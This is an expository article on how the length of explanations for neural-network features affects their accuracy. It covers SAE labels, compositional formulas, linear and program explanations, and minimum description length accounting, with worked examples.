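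Using the same texts doesn't remove the effect of wording. On Pythia-160M, the original labels scored 2.1 to 3.6 points higher on simulation than the three sets of paraphrases. Random variation in wording would average out over hundreds of features, but a consistent difference in style would not. A higher word limit probably changes style too, for example by encouraging full sentences instead of noun phrases.

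For detection, a difference of two or three points between label lengths would be larger than any that new draws or new wordings produced, but a one-point difference would not. For simulation, even three points could come from wording alone. These figures do not transfer directly to Zhang and Wang's ranking task, which uses a different score and different SAEs. Still, their 2.9-point gain is about the size of a rewording effect, so it is weak evidence that the added information caused it.

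### Longer labels from better explainers

Much larger gains come from explainers that test their labels. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts with several hypotheses about what a feature detects. A language model writes sentences to test each hypothesis, measures the feature's activation on them, and then accepts, rejects or revises it. The baseline was Neuronpedia, a public website with automatic labels for SAE features, and GPT-5 wrote the labels for both methods.

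Averaged over the 12 combinations of model and layer, predictive accuracy (a form of simulation) rose from 0.64 to 0.71. Generative accuracy, the share of sentences written from the label that strongly activate the feature, rose from 0.30 to 0.59. These averages cover only 120 features, ten for each combination.

Han and colleagues don't report word counts. Their examples include longer labels, but the extra words don't always account for the improvement. For one feature, the baseline label described English negative contractions ending in "n't", often in auxiliary or modal verbs. In tests, the feature did not activate on "won't" or "don't", and the new label began 'English "can't" contraction suffix detector'. Those five words correct the mistake in the 12-word baseline. The rest of the new label adds notes on spelling, punctuation and spillover, but the experiment does not show whether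 they help.

According to another new label, a feature for locks in computer code does not respond to "lock" in ordinary language. Such an exclusion is useful if the scorer would otherwise get those cases wrong. But the baseline label already described the feature as multithreading synchronization, so most scorers would probably have predicted no response to a sentence about a door lock anyway.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, train the explainer itself. It first learns to copy Neuronpedia's labels. In two further rounds, it learns to prefer labels whose generated sentences activate the feature more strongly. They show how the labels for two features changed:

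| Stage of training | HTML feature: words in label | HTML feature: generative accuracy | Ship feature: words in label | Ship feature: generative accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying existing labels | 5 | 0.0 | 7 | 0.0 |
| After the first round | 10 | 0.0 | 14 | 0.8 |
| After the second round | 14 | 1.0 | 17 | 1.0 |

The HTML feature is the clearer case. Its first label, "HTML tags and their attributes", scored zero. The second was twice as long but named the wrong tag, one for table footnotes, and also scored zero. The third named the superscript tags and got a perfect score. The extra length didn't help until the label was also correct, and the four-word label "superscript tags in HTML" might have scored just as well.

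Generative accuracy also favours narrow labels, because it doesn't test the cases a label leaves out. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" would get a perfect score despite leaving out "won't". Lists of possible triggers also score well, because the generated text can include many of them at once. He and colleagues give a 30-word label that names the programming language Dart and several of its files, classes and concepts. The sentence generated from it combined most of those terms, and the feature fired at 135.5, above its recorded maximum of 80.6. Such a label is useful for generating text that activates the feature, but it may be no better for predicting activations on ordinary text.

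Changing the explainer model can affect accuracy more than any word limit tested so far. He and colleagues compared Neuronpedia's default labels, written by GPT-4o mini, with labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 for the same features. The effect on generative accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 22, depending on the model and layer. When a newer explainer also writes longer labels, researchers could therefore mistake the explainer's effect for an effect of length.

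### What a clean experiment would hold fixed

A clean experiment would use the same features, explainer, scorer and texts at every length. The explainer would write one long label for each feature, and researchers would test every part of it against the feature's activations, then delete parts to make the shorter versions. If the explainer wrote a new label for each length instead, it might describe a different concept.

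It would also need controls with the same number of words but different information. For the "stop" feature, for example, suppose 20 of the 900 stray uses of "stop" come after "can't", where the feature does not fire.

| Label | Words | What the extra words add | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "stop" after "don't" | 3 | (starting point) | 0.60 |
| the word "stop" after "don't" | 5 | Nothing | 0.60 |
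| "stop" after "don't" or "can't" | 5 | A false detail | 0.50 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 5 | A true detail | 1.00 |

If the second label scored higher than the first in a real experiment, the scorer would be responding to length or style. The difference in score between the second and fourth labels measures the value of the true detail. Zhang and Wang's swapped-scene test also compares true and false labels, but it doesn't include a version without the extra detail or use real features.

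Wording is harder to hold fixed in ordinary prose. Researchers could write several paraphrases at each length and average their scores. They could also use a structured label language, in which the explainer builds every label from a small set of patterns, such as "word A after word B", joined by "and", "or" and "not". Each exception would then add the same kind of element, and two explainers that found the same rule would write nearly the same label. But some features respond to a tone or a loose topic, and a pattern for those would still need a free-form phrase.

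The scoring texts should include near misses, such as "stop" after "can't", because random texts would seldom reveal the false detail. The experiment should also repeat the scoring on several draws of texts, using the same texts for every label in each draw. Measuring a difference in simulation scores to within one point would take more than 1,000 features if the spread matches what van der Ben and colleagues found on Pythia-160M.

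## What longer formulas and programs gain

Researchers can measure a logical formula's length by counting the concepts it combines. A computer can search for formulas automatically, so researchers can raise the length limit and leave everything else unchanged. In one image classifier, raising the limit from one concept to ten increased the neurons' average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. It is unclear how much of that gain would carry over to new images, because the researchers scored the formulas on the same images they had used to find them.

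### Building a formula one concept at a time

Mu and Andreas (2020) introduced the method in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, which extends Network Dissection, an earlier method that labels each neuron with a single concept. In their main example, they explained the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 network trained to classify photographs of scenes. They used images in which people had marked the pixels that show each of 1,105 concepts, including objects, colours and types of scene.

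A neuron in this layer has an activation at every position in an image, so a formula has to describe where the neuron fires. The search has four steps:

1. Mark the pixels where the neuron's activation is in its top 0.5% across all images.
2. Compute the IoU between those pixels and the pixels of each concept, and keep the ten best concepts.
3. Join each formula kept so far to every concept, using AND, OR or AND NOT. Score the results and keep the ten best.
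4. Repeat step 3 up to the length limit, then return the formula with the highest IoU.

This is a beam search, with the ten formulas kept at each step as the beam. For neuron 483, "water" has an IoU of 0.14, "river" 0.08 and "blue" 0.006. The next step produces "water OR river", with an IoU of 0.15, and the one after that "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", with 0.16. (Another figure in the paper gives 0.13 for the same formula.) "Blue" is nearly useless as an explanation by itself, but excluding it removes areas of blue water where the neuron doesn't fire.

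The third concept adds only 0.01 to the IoU, but it suggested how to change the network's behaviour. Neuron 483 contributes strongly to the class "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas made the water in a picture of a swimming hole blue, ResNet-18 and three other networks changed their predictions, three of the four to "grotto" and one to "hot spring". A small gain in IoU can therefore be useful, though a single picture doesn't show how often.

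### Accuracy and uniqueness by length

Average IoU rose from 0.059 to 0.099, a gain of 68%, and Mu and Andreas found diminishing returns beyond ten concepts. Both averages are low. If the formula and the neuron covered equal areas, an IoU of 0.059 would mean that about 11% of each area overlapped, and 0.099 would mean about 18%, so most of the firing would still be unexplained.

The paper states the average only for lengths 1 and 10 and plots the other lengths, but one neuron shows how the gain can be spread across lengths. Its one-concept label, "bullring", has an IoU of 0.05. The IoU rises to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten, so more than half of the gain came from the first two added concepts. The ten-concept formula includes pitches, courts and baseball fields and excludes football fields and railings.

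Mu and Andreas also explained a small language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The concepts are facts about the pair of sentences, such as whether the second one contains "sleeping". They plot average IoU without giving the values, and report that it was still rising as formulas grew past 30 concepts.

A high IoU in the language network doesn't always indicate a good explanation. One five-concept formula has an IoU of 0.586, although Mu and Andreas say that their concepts do not explain the neuron well. The formula requires a noun in the first sentence and excludes pairs whose second sentence contains "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". Nearly every sentence about a scene has a noun, so the formula is probably true of most pairs. A formula true of every input has an IoU equal to the share of inputs on which the neuron fires, so "any pair of sentences" would score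 0.58 for a neuron that fires on 58% of inputs.

Longer formulas also distinguish neurons from each other. The table shows the share of distinct formulas that Mu and Andreas assigned to only one neuron.

| Maximum length | Vision network | Language network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 42% | 39% |
| 3 | 97% | 86% |
| 5 | 99% | 96% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

These percentages are shares of formulas, not of neurons. At length 1, each label in the vision network applied to 2.61 neurons on average, so the 512 neurons shared about 196 labels. About 82 of those labels applied to just one neuron each, so only 16% of the neurons had a label of their own. "Pool table" was the label for 15 neurons. At length 3, two neurons still shared the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

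Longer formulas would be unique more often even if they were wrong. With 1,105 concepts and three ways to join them, there are about 12 billion formulas of length 3, so 512 drawn at random would almost certainly all be different. Mu and Andreas take the increase in uniqueness as evidence that neurons are more specialised than single concepts suggest, but it is useful evidence only if the added concepts are also accurate.

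### Wider ranges and better searches

The original search explains only the top 0.5% of activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) sort a neuron's nonzero activations into clusters, from weakest to strongest, and search for a separate formula for each. They found that the explanation changes with the range of activations. Covering more of the range also makes the whole explanation longer, since five clusters with three concepts each come to 15 concepts per neuron.

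Beam search can also miss the best formula of a given length. It discards everything outside the beam, so it never finds a formula whose first two concepts score poorly together but whose third would have made it the best. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, built a search that cannot make this mistake, and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It uses the fact that

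IoU = (firing pixels the formula covers) / (all firing pixels + pixels the formula covers where the neuron is silent)

For each partial formula, the algorithm computes a ceiling, which is an IoU that no extension within the length limit can exceed, and a floor, which is an IoU that at least one such extension will reach. If one partial formula's ceiling is below another's floor, the algorithm can discard the first without trying its extensions. This never discards the best formula, because a ceiling may overestimate what the extensions can reach but never underestimates it.

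On the most complex dataset, the search took about an hour and a half per neuron. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that trying every formula would take 400 million hours. That seems too high, since their count of formulas and their assumed 0.005 seconds per formula give about 21,000 hours, which would still be impractical.

With a limit of three concepts, beam search returned a different formula from the optimal search for 9% of neurons in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet, 26% in EfficientViT and 39% in DenseNet-161. Among these neurons, optimal search raised the average IoU only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet-18, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet-161. Poor search is therefore not the main reason that three-concept formulas score so low.

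Beam search and the optimal search sometimes returned formulas that had the same IoU but gave readers different impressions. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset contains none. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which applies the exclusion only to flowers, where researchers can test it on the images. La Rosa and Gilpin call the untested part of the first formula "unverified". Such a clause doesn't affect IoU, so researchers can detect it only by checking which combinations occur in the data.

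### Does IoU reward length?

Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, object that IoU always favours longer formulas because the search optimises the same score it reports. In their example, the "bullring" neuron, IoU rises from 0.049 to 0.121, 0.157 and 0.169 as the formula grows. In ResNet-18, three-concept formulas had a higher IoU than single concepts for 99.8% of neurons.

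IoU penalises a bad clause, which is why adding "or can't" to the "stop" label lowered its score. But the search keeps a clause only if it raises IoU on the search data, and the best reachable IoU cannot fall when the length limit rises. A higher IoU on that data is therefore weak evidence that the longer formula is better.

Makinwa and colleagues propose a different measure:

Detection Accuracy = (images where the neuron fires on the region the explanation describes) / (images that contain such a region)

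By this measure, single concepts scored higher than three-concept formulas for 56% of the neurons in ResNet-18 and DenseNet-161 and for 54% of those in ResNet-50. In AlexNet, the formulas scored higher for 61% of neurons. Average Detection Accuracy generally fell as formulas grew from one concept to ten.

Detection Accuracy is a form of precision, counted by image, so it does not penalize an explanation for missing firings. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" already has perfect precision, so adding "or 'won't'" could not raise its score in a search guided by precision.

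The measure also has a bias against OR. Suppose concepts A and B never appear in the same image. The neuron fires on A in a of the m images that contain it, and on B in b of the n images that contain it. Then

Detection Accuracy of "A OR B" = (a + b) / (m + n)

which always lies between a/m and b/n. If the neuron responds to A in 90% of cases and to B in 80%, "A" alone scores higher than "A OR B", even if half of the firing is on B. Joining such concepts can never beat the better one, however many of them the neuron responds to. Only AND, AND NOT or concepts that occur together can raise the score.

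This helps to explain why, when Makinwa and colleagues used Detection Accuracy to choose the final formula from the beam, they got a single concept for 438 of the 512 neurons in ResNet-18, or about 85%. They then used it only as a stopping rule, so the search still ranked formulas by IoU but ended once Detection Accuracy stopped improving. Formula lengths varied more, and 245 neurons received single concepts. After inspecting those labels, they judged that 179 summarised the longer formula well. For the other 66, the search had failed to find a longer formula with higher Detection Accuracy.

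They also checked whether neurons with better-scoring explanations helped the network classify images correctly. On images where the neuron fired and the explanation applied, the correlation between Detection Accuracy and the network's accuracy was 0.49 for ordinary three-concept formulas, 0.36 when Detection Accuracy chose the formula and 0.53 when it only stopped the search. This favours the stopping rule, but the test is indirect because a neuron can have a good explanation without being useful to the network. In the language network that Mu and Andreas studied, neurons with better explanations tended to be active when the network was less accurate (correlation −0.60). Mu and Andreas attribute this to neurons that had learned crude shortcuts, which are easy to describe.

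La Rosa and colleagues recommend reporting several measures together. They pair Detection Accuracy, which is precision computed over pixels, with Activation Coverage, which is recall, the share of firing pixels that the formula covers. Comparing the two shows whether an added concept covers more firing pixels or only adds false alarms. But if researchers compute both on the data used to search for the formula, neither can show whether the concept will help on new data.

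### Clauses that fit by chance

A formula overfits when some of its clauses match chance patterns in the search data. Suppose the "stop" feature is noisy and fires on only 80 of the 100 cases of "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The correct rule then has an IoU of 0.80. Suppose a search can also add exceptions such as "unless the text mentions Tuesday", choosing from 10,000 words that each appear in a random five of the 100 cases.

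An exception raises the IoU most if all five of its cases are among the 20 where the feature stayed silent. The probability of this for any one word is

C(20, 5) / C(100, 5) ≈ 1 in 4,900

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five cases from n. Among 10,000 words, about two will pass by luck. Suppose the search finds two with no cases in common. On new data, each word again appears in five cases, but the feature fires on four of them, as it does elsewhere.

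| Rule | Cases where the rule applies | IoU on the search data | IoU on new data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct rule | 100 | 80/100 = 0.80 | 80/100 = 0.80 |
| With one lucky exception | 95 | 80/95 = 0.84 | 76/99 = 0.77 |
| With two lucky exceptions | 90 | 80/90 = 0.89 | 72/98 = 0.73 |

Each exception appears to improve the rule on the search data but makes it worse on new data. The gap between the last two columns shows this overfitting. Precision on the search data also rises with each exception, from 0.80 to 0.84 and then 0.89, so a stopping rule based on Detection Accuracy would accept both exceptions.

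Some of the gains that Mu and Andreas report could have the same cause. A search that keeps the best of thousands of candidates would raise the average even if the extra concepts matched only by chance. The statistical significance of the increase from 0.059 to 0.099 (p = 2 × 10⁻⁹) therefore doesn't show that the formulas would also be better on new images. Rare concepts are the most likely to match by chance, and Makinwa and colleagues dropped 12 of the 1,105 concepts because they had fewer than five samples. The language network offers even more opportunities for chance matches, with more than 4,000 concepts and 10,000 sentence pairs. Its rising scores past 30 concepts could be due to neurons that respond to many different words, overfitting, or both.

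The standard remedy for overfitting is to divide the data into three parts. Researchers search for explanations on the first part and use the second to decide whether to keep each added concept. Repeated decisions can overfit the explanation to the second part too, so researchers use the third only once, to score the finished explanation.

### Weighted sums of concepts

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) follows this procedure with explanations that are sums instead of logical formulas. An explanation such as "3 × snow + 1 × dog" predicts a strong activation for snow, a weaker one for dogs and the sum for a dog in the snow. One ResNet-50 neuron in the paper activates strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals. A logical formula cannot express this difference because it has to treat the neuron as either firing or silent.

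Oikarinen and Weng argue that a neuron's lower activations matter. When they switched off neurons in ResNet-50 one at a time, the 2% of images with the highest activations accounted for only about 10% of the total effect on the network's output. Clustered explanations also cover the lower range, but Oikarinen and Weng consider 15 interacting concepts per neuron too hard to understand.

They use 70% of the images to fit the weights, 10% to decide when to stop and 20% for the final score. The search adds a concept only if it raises the correlation between predicted and real activations by more than 0.02 on the second set, and never uses more than ten. They tried two sources of concepts, the dataset's own labels and a larger vocabulary that SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, applied to the images. In ResNet-50, they also compared the stopping rule with explanations of exactly four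 or five concepts:

| Number of concepts | Dataset labels: average length | Dataset labels: correlation | SigLIP: average length | SigLIP: correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always four | 4.00 | 0.296 | 4.00 | 0.355 |
| Search with the stopping rule | 4.37 | 0.292 | 4.68 | 0.377 |
| Always five | 5.00 | 0.314 | 5.00 | 0.377 |

The fifth concept added 0.018 with dataset labels and 0.022 with SigLIP. These gains were measured on about 10,000 images that were not used to write the explanations, so they are better evidence that length helps than any of the IoU figures. CLIP-Dissect, the best method that gives a single description, reached 0.187. Going from one concept to four therefore seems to add more per concept than going from four to five, although CLIP-Dissect differs from linear explanations in more than length.

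The stopping rule gained little. With SigLIP, its explanations scored the same as the five-concept ones and were about a third of a concept shorter on average. With dataset labels, its explanations were longer than the four-concept ones but scored slightly lower. Oikarinen and Weng still prefer the rule because it can give complicated neurons longer explanations than simple ones.

The rule produces very different lengths. With dataset labels, the average was 7.6 concepts for VGG-16, an older image network, and 1.5 for the newer ViT-L/32. ViT-L/32 also had a lower average correlation (0.19, compared with 0.43 for VGG-16), so its shorter explanations don't mean that its neurons are simpler. The search stops early both when one concept explains a neuron well and when no concept explains it at all.

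### Programs for attention heads

Programs can describe behaviour that would be awkward to write as a formula or a sum. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, write Python programs for attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine how much each token uses information from the others. For each text, a head produces a table of weights with one entry per pair of tokens. The program has to produce the same table from the text alone.

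Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the programs from summaries of each head's largest weights on short stories, and revised the best candidate once after seeing where it did well or badly. Hayes and colleagues then kept whichever version scored higher on held-out stories. They scored the programs with a version of IoU for weights, which sums the smaller of the real and predicted weights over all token pairs and divides by the sum of the larger ones.

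The best program for a head was usually one written for a different head. When the researchers tried every program in the library on every head, this was true for 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama. Switching to the best program raised the average IoU from about 0.54 to 0.69 in GPT-2 and from about 0.35 to 0.74 in TinyLlama. In Llama-3B, the best programs averaged 0.79.

Overfitting could explain part of this. A program written from one head's examples may include details that don't carry over to new stories, and Hayes and colleagues note that some programs add structure the head doesn't have. A simpler program written for another head would then score higher. The winners also benefit from being the best of hundreds of candidates, and their scores will be slightly too high if the same stories were used to choose and score them.

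Many of the heads may need only a short program, since a large share of those in GPT-2 attend mostly to the first token, which a line or two of code can reproduce. Hayes and colleagues tested whether programs could stand in for the heads by putting them into the models, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. Programs of the wrong type raised it by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced. But in TinyLlama, switching off the first quarter of the heads did no more damage than replacing them with programs, so a high IoU there is weak evidence that the program captures anything important.

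### Size and accuracy together

Hayes and colleagues chose programs by IoU alone, with no penalty for size. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) does compare size with accuracy, for programs that predict what people and AI agents will do next. Across different numbers of candidate programs, higher accuracy went with shorter programs, although the method did not score length. This fits the idea that simpler programs generalise better, but it doesn't show that shortening a program would make it more accurate. Simple behaviour is easier to predict and also takes less code to describe, and a larger pool of candidates could produce programs that are both shorter and more accurate.

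*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compares the size and accuracy of labels on the same kinds of features. It introduces a structured language for labels, with patterns for an exact string, all forms of a word, and a category such as colours. A label can join patterns or limit them to a context such as politics. GPT-4o mini wrote labels in this language and in prose for 100 features from each layer of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B.

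The structured labels had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two standard prose methods. For one feature, the prose label used 17 words to describe the string "54" and its links to years, times and events, while the structured label gave only the string. The structured labels were statistically no worse than prose for all three sets of features on a test of whether text generated from the label activates the feature. For detection, Boggust and colleagues could establish this only for GPT-2 Small.

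The structured labels were about three-quarters as long as one method's prose labels and less than a third as long as the other's, and they were about as accurate on at least some scores. They are probably shorter because the structured language can't express filler or loose associations. The methods also gave the explainer different numbers of examples, ten for the structured labels and five or 20 for the prose ones, so the language may not account for the whole result.

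## Weighing a label's cost in bits against what it predicts

Some of the structured labels were shorter than the prose ones and no less accurate, which makes the choice easy. Choosing between a short label and a longer one that predicts more is harder. Researchers can express both a label's length and the value of its predictions in bits, since they can't subtract a word count from a correlation.

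### The two-part code

A sender has a text and a record of where a feature fired on it, and a receiver has only the text. In a two-part code, the sender first transmits an explanation, which the receiver uses to predict where the feature fires. The sender then transmits the corrections needed to recover the full record. A more accurate explanation needs fewer corrections, but it usually takes more bits to send.

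Minimum description length (MDL) is the rule of choosing the explanation with the smallest total. Jorma Rissanen introduced it in 1978, along with the two-part code for statistical models, according to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019). The total is

L(H) + L(D | H)

where H is the hypothesis (here, the label), D is the data (here, the record of firings) and L is a length in bits. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, argues that the second term has only one reasonable definition when the hypothesis gives probabilities: L(D | H) = −log₂ P(D | H). An outcome to which the receiver gave probability p therefore costs log₂(1/p) bits. Language models train on this same quantity, under the name of cross-entropy loss.

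Suppose the receiver knows only that a feature fires on 1% of tokens. Each firing costs log₂(100), or about 6.64 bits, and each silent token costs about 0.0145 bits. The average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or 0.0808 bits per token. (A code can use a fraction of a bit per token by encoding many tokens together.)

A receiver using a label needs a probability that the feature will fire on each token, not just a yes or no. If the receiver were certain that the feature would not fire and it did, the correction would take infinitely many bits. If the receiver had given it a one-in-a-thousand chance of firing, the correction would take about ten bits. Researchers could turn a scorer's yes-or-no answers into probabilities by measuring how often the feature fires on tokens that received each answer.

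### When a longer label pays for itself

Let n be the number of tokens. Without an explanation, the sender transmits n × (bits per token without it). With one, the sender transmits the explanation and then n × (bits per token with it). Subtracting the second total from the first gives

net gain = n × (bits per token without the explanation − bits per token with it) − bits in the explanation

In an invented example, a 60-bit label lowers the code length for the 1% feature from 0.0808 to 0.05 bits per token, and a 400-bit label lowers it to 0.04.

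| Tokens | Net gain, 60-bit label | Net gain, 400-bit label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 308 − 60 = 248 | 408 − 400 = 8 |
| 100,000 | 3,080 − 60 = 3,020 | 4,080 − 400 = 3,680 |

The longer label is 340 bits longer but saves another 0.01 bits per token, so it gives a lower total number of bits once there are more than 340/0.01 = 34,000 tokens.

*Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) does a similar calculation outside interpretability, for a system that builds a vocabulary to describe events. A specialised operator for one type of event adds five bits to the vocabulary and saves one bit per use, so five uses offset the addition. The dataset contains 110 events of that type.

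### Misses cost more than false alarms

The two-part code can rank labels differently from IoU. The table below applies it to the invented "stop" sample, where the feature fires on 100 of a million tokens, and counts each word of a label as 16 bits. The totals assume that the receiver already knows how often the feature fires where the label applies and where it doesn't. Sending those rates would add roughly 20 to 30 bits to each total and would not change the ranking.

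| Label | Label bits | Correction bits | Total bits | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No label | 0 | 1,473 | 1,473 | |
| "stop" | 16 | 469 | 485 | 0.10 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 48 | 642 | 690 | 0.60 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 80 | 0 | 80 | 1.00 |

The five-word label needs by far the fewest bits in total, but the one-word label needs fewer than the three-word label despite having a much lower IoU. With "stop", the receiver knows that all 100 firings are among 1,000 tokens, and picking them out takes about 4.7 bits each. With "'stop' after 'don't'", the 40 missed firings could be anywhere among almost a million tokens, and locating them takes about 16 bits each. A receiver who guessed that the missed firings were probably on other uses of "stop" would need fewer bits, so the result depends partly on what the receiver assumes.

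### Chance patterns and real detail

Grünwald lists automatic protection against overfitting among the advantages of MDL. The noisy version of the "stop" feature, which fires on only 80 of the 100 cases its rule covers, illustrates this. Correcting the rule on those cases takes about 72 bits. Adding an exception that fits by chance, such as "unless Tuesday", lowers that to about 60 bits, but the two extra words add 32 bits to the label. MDL therefore rejects the exception without new data, even though it improves both IoU and precision on the search data.

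Under MDL, the same exception would belong in the label if it were real. If the feature were always inactive when the text mentioned Tuesday, the exception would save about 1,240 bits on a sample 100 times larger, and its two words would still take 32 bits to encode. A chance pattern would be very unlikely to persist in the larger sample.

With enough data, then, almost any real improvement in prediction saves more bits than the label adds. Paulo and colleagues collected activations on 10 million tokens, and most of their features fired on less than 0.1% of the data. For a feature that fires on exactly 0.1%, the record of where it fires takes about 114,000 bits without a label. A 30-token label at 16 bits per token takes 480 bits, so it shortens the total if it removes half a percent of that record. A 300-word label would have to remove a little over 4%. MDL alone will not keep a label readable,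 because it doesn't account for the time it takes to read one.

On a small test set, the same rule can reject every useful label. Paulo and colleagues compared explanation methods using 100 texts per feature on which the feature fires and 100 on which it doesn't. A receiver who knows that the feature fires on half of the texts needs one bit per text to learn which ones, or 200 bits in total. A perfect label would save all 200 bits, but if the label itself took 480 bits, the net gain would be −280 bits.

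The number of tokens therefore determines how much accuracy counts relative to length, and researchers have to choose it. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2023) uses an explicit weight, α, to score descriptions of a language model's behaviour. The score is the length of the description plus α times the average number of bits still needed to specify an output. The paper suggests a larger α when there are many outputs to explain.

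Gauderis and colleagues avoid the exchange rate by setting a minimum level of faithfulness and choosing the least complex explanation that reaches it. They argue that this is possible because researchers can inspect the network directly instead of inferring it from noisy data. If the requirement in the invented example is at most 0.05 bits per token, their rule selects the 60-bit label for any amount of text. If the limit is 0.045, only the 400-bit label qualifies. The label no longer grows with the data, but a strict requirement could still lead to a label so long that nobody would read it.

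### The code and the receiver's knowledge

The bit counts above depend on a list of 65,536 words at 16 bits each. Grünwald warns that a hypothesis can be very long under one code and short under another, which can make the choice between hypotheses arbitrary. Suppose researchers encoded exceptions using a list of only 10,000 words and used no bits for "unless" or "or". Each exception would then take 13.3 bits. The two lucky exceptions to the noisy "stop" rule would take 26.6 bits together and save 26.9, so they would narrowly qualify under MDL.

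Researchers could instead calculate a label's bits from a language model's probabilities. A phrase with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so familiar phrases take fewer. If a model gave each word of "names of people and places" a probability of 1/16, the label would take 20 bits. If it gave each word of "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" a probability of 1/1,000, that label would take about 50 bits, even though both labels are five words long and take about the same time to read.

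Choosing a code amounts to deciding in advance which explanations are likely. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes MDL as replacing an unknown prior probability with one that the code fixes. Suppose coding with a language model shortened the 400-bit label to 200 bits, perhaps because the label used stock phrases, and left the other at 60 bits. The break-even point would fall from 34,000 tokens to 14,000. With millions of tokens, the choice of code would seldom change which label is preferred, but label length would hardly matter either.

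The sender and receiver have to agree on the code before they see the data, as *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) specifies for its two-part messages. Otherwise they could agree that a single 0 stands for the correct rule, however long that rule is.

Shared knowledge can have a similar effect without any cheating. The label "base64" needs only one word because the receiver already knows the term. If the receiver is a language model, its knowledge is stored in billions of parameters that the calculation leaves out. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) similarly treats the parameters of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as "shared infrastructure" and excludes them from the bit count.

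Leaving background knowledge out of the bit count is harmless when researchers compare two labels for the same receiver, because that knowledge would add the same amount to both totals. It becomes a problem when a label moves from one receiver to another. A scorer trained on text about an obscure programming library could predict activations well from the library's name alone, so the label would have a high net gain in bits even though it would mean nothing to most people.

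A receiver may also be able to predict activations from how researchers built the test. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a scorer can do well on data from standard pipelines without using the explanation. For example, one pipeline always marked the same position in its incorrect fuzzing examples. Chen then cut windows from natural text at random points, where the best rule based on position alone scored 0.015. On these windows, one scorer's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 with the right explanations and at 0.013 with shuffled ones.

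Such cues would inflate the net gain if researchers left them out of the baseline. In the invented example, suppose a receiver could reach 0.06 bits per token without a label, and the figures with the labels stayed the same. Over 10,000 tokens, the short label's net gain would fall from 248 bits to 40, and the long label's from 8 to −200. The break-even point between the two labels would not change, because both gains use the same baseline.

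### MILAN

MILAN, a method for labelling neurons in vision models, comes close to this kind of accounting. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, represent each neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions marked. They collected 60,000 human descriptions of such image sets and trained two models on them. One estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person who saw the regions E would write the description d. The other estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write d for any neuron. MILAN searches for a description with high pointwise mutual information:

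pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

By Bayes' rule, this equals log p(E | d) − log p(E), which in base 2 is the number of bits the description saves in specifying the regions. It is the first part of the net gain and does not subtract the bits needed to state the description itself.

Charging for the description at its price under p(d), which is −log p(d) bits, would give

pmi(d; E) + log p(d) = log p(d | E)

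The description with the highest net gain would then be the one people are most likely to write. Hernandez and colleagues rejected this criterion because people's descriptions are often accurate but generic. For instance, people described one neuron as responding to text, when it responds specifically to text on screens.

Charging nothing caused a different problem. Subtracting log p(d) penalises common words such as "the", so the descriptions tended to be disfluent. Hernandez and colleagues therefore gave that term a weight of 0.2:

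log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d) = pmi(d; E) + 0.8 log p(d)

The right-hand side shows that MILAN in practice charges each description 80% of its bits, although Hernandez and colleagues don't present it that way. (The equality assumes that the two trained models are consistent with each other, which is only roughly true.)

The size of the length penalty can determine which description scores best. One neuron in the paper responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. The numbers below are invented.

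| Description | Bits in the description | Bits it saves | Score with no charge | Score with 80% charge | Score with full charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| grass | 6 | 4 | 4 | −0.8 | −2 |
| grass around animals | 12 | 9 | 9 | −0.6 | −3 |

The more specific description scores higher when we subtract none or 80% of each description's length in bits, and the generic one scores higher when we subtract the full length. A description can be useful even if its score is negative, because the baseline p(E) already averages over every description a person might have written.

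Hernandez and colleagues tested both versions on four networks held out from training. They measured similarity to human descriptions with BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning as well as wording. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, and the version equivalent to counting all of a label's bits against it scored between 0.27 and 0.34. MILAN scored higher on all four networks, by 0.01 to 0.08. Counting the bits less heavily seems to have helped, but the test measured agreement with people's descriptions, not how well anyone could predict activations from the labels.

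### Surprisal scoring

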